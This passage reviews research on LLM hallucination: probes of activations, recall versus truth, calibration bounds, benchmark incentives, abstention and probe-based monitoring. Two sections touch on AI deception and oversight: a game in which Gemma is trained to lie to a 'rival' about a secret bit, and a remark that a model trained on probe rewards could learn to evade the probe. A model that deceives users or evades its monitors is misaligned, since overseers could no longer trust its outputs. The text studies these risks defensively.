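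This difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the probes are detecting retrieval. Whether a model has stored a minor politician's birthplace depends on its training, while a long calculation is hard for every model. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, roughly where attention starts to carry retrieved attributes to the end of the prompt.

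### What activations add to output signals

Even model-specific information may already be available from the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for the confidence of the model's output removed an average of 60.3% of a probe's signal across 14 models. Output-based predictors could not recover the rest, and the amount left depended on the model's architecture and training.

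The study by Li and colleagues shows how the choice of baseline can change how useful activations appear. In their open-ended task, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to give the catalogue number of a hacking technique or software weakness. An answer counted as an error only if its number didn't exist in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong entry passed.

For Qwen, a probe of the activations alone had an AUROC of 0.944, while a classifier given only the catalogue numbers in the answer reached 0.983. The same invented numbers could occur in both the training and the test data, so this classifier could have partly memorized them. A classifier using all the output signals reached 0.989, and adding the activations raised this by only 0.0016.

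Across both models and both tasks, the gain from activations ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0596. The largest gain was for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where it often explained its choice. The first baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain fell to 0.0387, so about a third of the gain first attributed to the activations was available from the response text.

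The gains on catalogue numbers were small partly because there was little room for improvement. The activations closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for both models on catalogue numbers, and 16 to 17% on multiple-choice questions with the full response included. By this measure, their contribution was modest but fairly steady. The output baseline took a lot of computation because it included how consistent the model's answers were across repeated attempts at the same question. A probe that needs only one response may therefore be useful even if it mostly duplicates the output signals.

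An earlier version of a paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that a direction learned from 50 labelled questions chose correct answers far more often than the model's output probabilities, which used no labels. The current version covers 12 models and is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the earlier gains no longer represent the group's conclusion.

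### Judgements behind a misplaced cut-off

A probe can also seem more accurate than the model because researchers have misread the model's output. By 2023, researchers had shown that a model could answer "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe of its activations gave "no" a higher probability. Sometimes probes were more accurate on certain inputs and direct questions on others, and combining the two could improve accuracy.

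In the small model that answered "yes" to every logic question, Villuri and colleagues traced most of this gap to a misplaced cut-off on the margin, the difference between the output scores for "yes" and "no":

m = (w_yes − w_no) · h.

Here h is the final activation, and w_yes and w_no are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. The model answers "yes" if the margin m is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 1. Both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, but the model answers "yes" to all four. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 3.5 would correct both errors without adding any information.

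The real model's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Adding four solved examples to the prompt moved that average almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy from 50% to 81.9%. The examples left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged, so they helped mainly by moving the margins relative to the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 versions with meaningful answer labels, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the average margin was from zero.

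A cut-off can't explain every failure. When arbitrary letters replaced "yes" and "no", a larger model sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.03. It had distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them. An 8-billion-parameter model failed differently, with neither "yes" nor "no" appearing in 113 of its 1,200 free responses.

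Part of the probe's success did not depend on logic. A probe given only the conclusion still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, presumably because some false conclusions were implausible by themselves. When the researchers made false conclusions by swapping the roles of the things described, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Most of the signal in these cases therefore came from comparing the conclusion with the premises.

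Villuri and colleagues also built a test in which plausibility could not help. Given a list of moves on a grid, the model had to classify a statement about the final position as true or false. Every false position was the true endpoint of another route. For routes of two or three moves, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704 and the margin 0.587, so the activations contained information that the output didn't express well. For routes of four to six moves, the figures were 0.581 and 0.538. The model apparently couldn't follow the longer routes, so its activations contained little information for the probe to find.

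### Recall without truth

A probe that passes all these tests, and detects something specific to the model that the output doesn't contain, might still be detecting whether the model has recalled something about the subject rather than whether the recalled answer is right. A model trained on a lot of text about Barack Obama may link him strongly with Chicago. That link gives the right answer to a question about where he worked but the wrong answer to one about where he was born.

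Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They collected 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the answers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B into correct answers, associated hallucinations and unassociated hallucinations. An associated hallucination is a wrong answer that depends strongly on the subject, such as "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer that does not depend strongly on the subject. An example would be "Portland" as the birthplace of someone the model has learned nothing about.

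To measure dependence on the subject, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the next-token distribution before the change, P, with the one after it, Q. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

and the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, if the two distributions have no token in common. The cut-off between the two kinds of hallucination was the average divergence for correct answers. For Llama, 1,406 wrong answers were above it and 7,381 were below.

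Associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers inside the model. Changing the activations at the subject affected both similarly, as did changing those at the end of the prompt. The researchers had used the blocking experiment to define the groups, so associated hallucinations were certain to show a strong flow of attention from the subject. They had not used the other two interventions for sorting, so those results are better evidence of a shared process.

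In the early layers, the last-token activations pointed in similar directions for all prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, as information about different subjects pushed the activations apart. It fell only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, whose activations stayed closer to whatever the prompts had in common.

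The researchers then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from one kind of hallucination at a time, using 1,000 examples of each. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
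| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, the signals had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Page views do almost as well as the probes on unassociated hallucinations, even though they contain no information about the particular answer. Much of what a probe detects in those cases may therefore be whether the subject is well known.

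Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions instead of hallucinating. They paired 1,000 hallucinations of one kind with refusals and kept 1,000 correct answers unchanged, then tested the model on new questions.

| Kind of hallucination used in training | Unassociated refused | Associated refused | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

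After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model was about as likely to refuse a question it would have answered correctly as one that would have led to an associated hallucination. The training taught it to detect missing associations but not false ones.

This problem is more serious when associated hallucinations are more common. They made up 16% of Llama's errors in this data. For the best-known third of subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations, so associated hallucinations made up about 29% of the errors. For the least-known subjects, they made up only about 1%. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector's overall AUROC on a test of obscure facts will overstate how well it works in use.

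The paper's title suggests a more general conclusion than these results support. The best probe had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63 on associated hallucinations. These are poor but above chance, so the activations may contain some information about truth as well as recall. The probes also seem to have used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written its answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself.

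Judging whether a finished statement is true may also differ from predicting the model's own errors. Marks and Tegmark's better probes handled both plain and negated statements, which a probe that detected only recall could not have done. The best explanation of these results together is that models can have information about whether simple statements are true, but probes of a model's own answers rely mainly on whether it has recalled anything.

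### New wordings, new subjects and the model's own text

A probe that detected truth itself should work on any statement whose truth the model can assess, but most probes don't transfer that easily. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills. More training examples may not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction from trivia, and by 2,560 examples it had stopped improving on almost every set of questions.

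A probe can fail after a change as small as adding "not" to a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. The failure could come from the model or only from the probe, because the directions that separate true from false can differ between plain and negated statements.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations by training and testing new probes on each altered version of the statements. If a new probe succeeds, the information must still be in the activations. New probes succeeded on negated statements, at least when they were non-linear, which suggests that the trained probe caused the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found.

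Other changes did remove information from the activations. Haller and colleagues added typing errors and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements, both probes of Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Probe performance fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, was the least robust, while one small Gemma model was hardly affected.

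Translating the statements harmed the probes more than its effect on predictability would suggest. Translation is also a more informative test than heavy typing errors, which may make a name unreadable to anyone, though the translations were done by machine and may contain mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B's own true-or-false judgements got worse even faster than the probes did, so the problem was not confined to probing. A model's information about whether a statement is true seems to depend on the statement's wording, much as recall does.

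Haller and colleagues also ran a test limited to exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The probes did better on these questions, but their performance declined about as quickly when the text changed. So a correct answer to the usual wording does little to guarantee that the model can assess the same fact in another form.

Moving from prepared statements to text that models write themselves creates a further difficulty for probes. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got almost the same results, including for the statements that OPT had written, so the published result is reliable for that data.

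Servedio and colleagues objected to the data itself. The random replacements had produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A language model is unlikely to write that sentence, so detecting it is little evidence that a probe can detect hallucinations. They chose false statements that were plausible to the model. They also tried to leave out facts the model didn't have, by keeping only those for which the true statement was more plausible to the model than most of the alternatives. They built a second dataset from the model's own answers to questions. Their results confirmed the earlier findings only in part, and probes still had difficulty with text that the models had generated.

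### A label with two meanings

Labels can also be ambiguous in a way that no amount of similar training data will correct. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a user who claims to be a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it gave the rival a false answer in every test.

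A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with the ally had an AUROC of only 0.006 when tested on conversations with the rival. One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But with the ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe has learned. With the rival they are always opposite, which means that

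AUROC(true bit) = 1 − AUROC(answer the model should give).

A score of 0.006 as a detector of the true bit means the probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. Jayabahu then trained a second probe on conversations of both kinds, so that the true bit and the required answer no longer always matched. This probe recovered the true bit from the same test activations with an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the bit was still there. But the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the ambiguity.

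In another test, Jayabahu used several differently worded instructions to tell Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals. For one wording, a new probe trained under that wording scored 0.080 on conversations with the rival, while a probe trained under a different wording scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on conversations with the ally, so testing them on more of those conversations could not have shown which one would fail with the rival.

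This experiment did not test stored facts, because the bit was written in the prompt. In versions where the model had to infer the bit, none of the tested models deceived reliably. But probes of stored facts can have the same ambiguity. For example, Marks and Tegmark's uncontroversial statements would get the same labels whether they were labeled for truth or for common belief. A researcher could separate the two only by including popular misconceptions or truths that few people believe.

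### Whether the model uses the information

A model may carry information in its activations without using it. Suppose an activation has two entries and the output step reads only the first. A probe could read the truth perfectly from the second, although changing that entry would have no effect on what the model writes. To test for use, researchers intervene on the activation. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it with

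h′ = h − (h · w)w.

For h = (3, 2) and w = (0, 1), this gives h′ = (3, 0). If removing the direction leaves the output the same, the model either didn't use this direction or could get the same information from another. Researchers can also add the direction. A change in the output then shows that the model can respond to it, but a large addition may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

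Marks and Tegmark found that shifting a model's activations along a truth direction changed its output, but so did shifting them along a direction for likely text. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) got more truthful answers by changing the activity of particular attention heads.

Villuri and colleagues' margin offers another way to study whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The model's choice between "yes" and "no" depends on the margin by definition, so any information about validity in the margin affects that choice. The researchers measured how many standard deviations separated valid from invalid conclusions along the margin and along the best probe direction. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the separation was 1.72 for the margin and 2.28 for the probe. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it was 3.74 for both, so the larger model's output used a direction that separated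 the two groups as well as the probe's did.

The larger model got 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrong, and a probe trained on other arguments gave the right verdict on 63.4% of those 82. Each question had two options, so a probe that always agreed with the model would have scored 0% on them, and random guessing would average 50%. The model's activations therefore contained some information that it failed to use in its answers, though not enough to correct its errors reliably.

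The model was judging conclusions it had been given, which is a different use of information from choosing an answer. Cheang and colleagues found that intervening at the subject and at the end of the prompt strongly affected what the model wrote, whether the answer was correct or an associated hallucination. The activations that carry recalled information clearly influence the answer, but the evidence that a separate truth signal also influences it comes mostly from settings in which the model is asked to judge a statement.

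## What this means for eliminating hallucination

A model can stop stating falsehoods without knowing every answer, because it can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple program that does this. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's web page summarising the paper, which has the same title, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

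A program that answers only from a fixed list is reliable because it can check whether the list contains an answer. A language model that writes about any subject has no such list, and probes of its activations only partly show which facts it has stored. Training also pushes the model to answer rather than abstain, first through the text it learns to imitate and later through the tests developers use to compare models.

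### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a good predictor of text will invent facts even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means that it produces statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it was trained on.

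Suppose the training text contains ten statements of someone's birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Darwin's, and the other three are for three people mentioned only once. Under an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of statements that appeared exactly once, here 3/10, predicts how often the next statement will be new. About 30% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source should therefore be about new people. A calibrated model has to match this rate, so about 30% of its birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It has to guess those dates, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

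Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. For restaurant meals, H is so much larger than F that the third term hardly matters. For birthdays, each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which makes the bound almost uninformative.

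The 2025 paper has a tighter version, which also allows for questions and for training text that includes "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In this version, s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ is the miscalibration. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If people ask about each person's birthday as often as the text mentions it, a calibrated model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

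Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result, which links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. A language model can take this test by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If m is its share of mistakes on the test and |V| is the number of valid statements, then

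error rate when writing ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 20% of the training text. This adds 10% to m, because true statements are only half of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its output must also be statements below the cut-off. True statements can make up only a little of that 20%, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. False statements that the model wrongly accepts also add at least twice as much to its rate of false output as to m.

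These bounds don't cover facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, which models rarely get wrong. They also don't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since most publications appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for those errors and suggested that limited model capacity could be one cause. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts, so missing facts explain only a small part of their errors. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the 2023 bound no longer sets a meaningful minimum hallucination rate if the training corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, although the paper also derives new lower bounds.

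The bounds apply only to the extent that a model is calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately miscalibrating a model, by shifting probability towards facts it had learned well, reduced hallucination. Further training after pretraining can have a similar effect. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. They matched less closely afterwards, which Kalai and Vempala interpret as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations.

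### Tests that reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, developers haven't trained models more thoroughly to decline because benchmarks rarely reward it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem in training on human feedback, because people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

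Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in the expanded version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They tested two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

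A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, while one with an 80% chance would expect to gain 0.2. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is better than none.

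With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. This reverses the ranking, but both models would score higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. When they told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore been declining some questions it could answer correctly, along with many it would have answered wrongly.

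Stating a penalty for wrong answers doesn't ensure that a model can judge how likely it is to be right. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative average scores when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a model has to infer from the context how much an error matters.

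### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate. Every model has questions it can't answer correctly. The fact may be missing from its training data, or the answer may take more computation than any machine can do in a reasonable time, such as working out the contents of a well-encrypted message. A model that answers every question must therefore get some of them wrong.

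Kalai and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to answer every question. "I don't know" is a valid response to a request to decrypt a message, and the program with the database and calculator shows that a system can avoid all errors. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. Their theorem implies that an error-free model can't also match the statistics of its training text.

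This reply refutes the claim that every model must hallucinate, but it doesn't show that a model can be both free of errors and broadly useful, because the program avoids errors by declining almost everything. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses.

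A threshold also allows some errors. If a model answers whenever it is at least 90% confident, and its confidence is accurate, up to 10% of its answers will still be wrong. Researchers also call accurate confidence "calibration", but a model can be calibrated in this sense without inventing birthdays if it assigns low confidence to its guesses and doesn't state them. Developers have to choose how many correct answers to withhold to avoid a given number of wrong ones. The better a model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, the fewer correct answers it has to withhold.

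### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Models that have learned to decline seem to decide partly on whether they recognise the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break an activation x into a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each dⱼ is a direction, often with a meaning people can recognise, and aⱼ is its strength. The autoencoder has a very large number of directions, but training keeps most strengths at zero for any one activation. Researchers often call the directions features.

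Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types of subject. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One responded to known names, including "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown names, including "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

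The features also affected the chat version of the model. Strengthening the feature for unknown names, by adding its direction to the activations, made the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the feature for known names lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but in one case the model gave a date of birth for Wilson Brown, an invented player.

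The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves. A better test was to remove the direction for unknown names from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The model then declined to answer far less often, which suggests that it normally relies on this direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it learned to decline questions. The features therefore already existed, and chat training appears to have connected them to refusal. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made refusal more likely and also reduced attention to the subject in the heads that normally carry the subject's attributes to the end of the prompt. The feature therefore also interferes with the retrieval step that Geva and colleagues described.

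Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a related account of Claude in 2025, in which the model declines to answer by default and features for familiar names turn that default off. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that such features influence whether a model attempts an answer.

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model hasn't stored the requested fact. The name turns off the default refusal, and the model then guesses. This may be what happened when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and each gave a different wrong one. A mechanism that responds to names also can't detect a false association, such as Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the name is familiar and the model does recall something about it.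 This would explain why Cheang and colleagues' refusal training helped so little with these errors.

### Four kinds of error and what can reach them

Wrong answers to factual questions have at least four different causes, and no single remedy works equally well on all of them.

| Cause of the error | Example | What can help | What helps little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights don't contain the fact | The birthday of a private person | Declining, or looking it up | More reasoning |
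| The model holds the fact but doesn't recall it | The tenth king of Nepal | Reasoning, or choosing among several attempts | Further training on the same fact |
| The model recalls a false association | Chicago as Obama's birthplace | Checking the answer against a source | Declining when a name is unfamiliar |
| The model learned a falsehood from its data | A popular misconception | Better data, corrective training or a reliable source | Checking the model's own confidence |

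A model can prevent any kind of error by declining to answer at the right moment. But when it has stored a fact and fails to recall it, declining gives up an answer that a little reasoning might have produced.

A learned falsehood is hard to detect from inside the model because the model is accurately recalling what its training text contained. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues. That training has to add information about which statements are false, since the model may store the falsehood as strongly as any truth.

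Retrieval from an outside source can in principle correct all four kinds. Kalai and Vempala recommended consulting a database of facts even if it contains nothing beyond the training data, because a model may fail to reproduce facts it has seen. But the source must contain the right answer, and the model must search for it, find it and use it. Even with lookup, about two-thirds of the claims in *Co-LMLM*'s biographies were unsupported. When a search finds nothing, the model again has to choose between declining and guessing.

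### Catching errors as the model writes

Early attempts to use truth directions, such as Kenneth Li and colleagues' 2023 work, changed the model's activations while it answered. Pushing activations towards "true" may help a model express something it has already recalled, but it can't supply a missing birthday. More recent methods use probes to find likely errors and then act only on those.

Obeso and colleagues built a probe that scores every token as the model writes it. They asked models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, then marked each name, date or citation in the answers as supported or unsupported. They trained a linear probe on a late layer to predict these labels from the activation at each token, and gave each item the highest score among its tokens.

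On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's weights raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, reached only 0.71 and required much more computation. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones.

Claude's labels were imperfect. A person who checked 50 items agreed with 84% of its labels. In another check, Claude found 80.6% of the errors that researchers had inserted into Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues also counted an item as hallucinated if the search found too little information about it. The probe may therefore have learned in part to detect obscure names, which are wrong more often than familiar ones, but not always. Probes trained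 on one model also worked on text from others, which means that much of the signal isn't specific to what one model has stored.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3 12B as well as to monitor it. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction is good, and reinforcement learning makes the successful responses more likely.

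The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Only 10 percentage points came from a change in what the model wrote without help, and another 13 came from retracting or correcting false claims. The largest part, 35 points, came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model more careful in the rest of its answer. With the same monitoring but no reinforcement learning, the original model hallucinated roughly 31% less, so a large part of the benefit didn't depend on changing its weights.

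Monitoring caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Of the hallucinations it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and did neither for the other 42%. The trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before training, so its lower error rate did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

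The probes learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web search, and a similar Gemini system judged the final results. Consistent mistakes by Gemini could therefore have affected both training and evaluation, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. The probes were about 90 times cheaper to use than Gemini. They also chose better corrections than Gemma did when asked to rate its own, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 attempts to choose from. This is further evidence that activations can contain useful information that is missing from a model's answers to direct questions.

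A model trained with a probe as its reward may learn to evade the probe instead of becoming more accurate. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations training couldn't change. They saw no sign of evasion, but say that longer training might produce it.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Another approach is to train a model to judge, before it answers, how likely it is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, did this with ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They tested the models on whole topics left out of the training data. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, predictions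 from a linear probe on the adapted model correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Part of the difference may come from using a probe instead of the model's stated confidence.

Yax and colleagues then examined what the models had learned to predict. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model gives to the correct option. They compared it with consistency, which depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are:

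consistency = 1 − H / log M.

Here M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of about 0.88.

On medical topics outside the training data, one Qwen model's predictions of its chances of answering correctly correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. The predictions were much too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions again tracked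 consistency.

Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. On other kinds, it relies on how strongly it favors its answer. An error that the model strongly favors may therefore be undetectable from inside the model. The models studied were fairly small and answered without written reasoning, so it is uncertain whether larger models have the same limit.

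More encouragingly, *CALIBER* (2026) reports that confidence training on mathematics problems also improved calibration on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model could achieve this by tracking how consistent its answers are, because answers it would give every time are right more often than answers that vary. Calibration is an average over many questions, so it can improve while the model remains confident about particular false answers.

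Small models could also be fairly reliable if they declined more questions. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), smaller models were less accurate than larger ones but ranked their answers by confidence about as well. However, *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse.

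### Error and abstention rates in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues measured how often four leading models answered SimpleQA questions wrongly. They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. The percentages below follow from the paper's average scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
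|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the check, Gemini had the highest accuracy, but it almost never declined to answer. Claude gave far fewer correct answers, but its error rate was close to Gemini's because it declined a third of the questions. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so these error rates are much higher than they would be for typical questions.

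Newer models have since replaced all four. The website Live in the Future lists spring 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, with hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so a high rate means the model seldom declines when it should. The website instead treats it as a share of all questions and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives 1.5 wrong answers for every correct one. If GPT-5.5's accuracy was 57%, as the website reports, it would have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined 6%, or about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one.

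The consistency check on SimpleQA removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and a third of Claude's. It also lowered the share of correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. The check works well when a model has nothing to recall and guesses differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Even with the check, 13% of the answers Gemini gave were wrong, as were 37% of Claude's. For most of these errors, the model must have given the same wrong answer twice or failed to detect that its answers differed.
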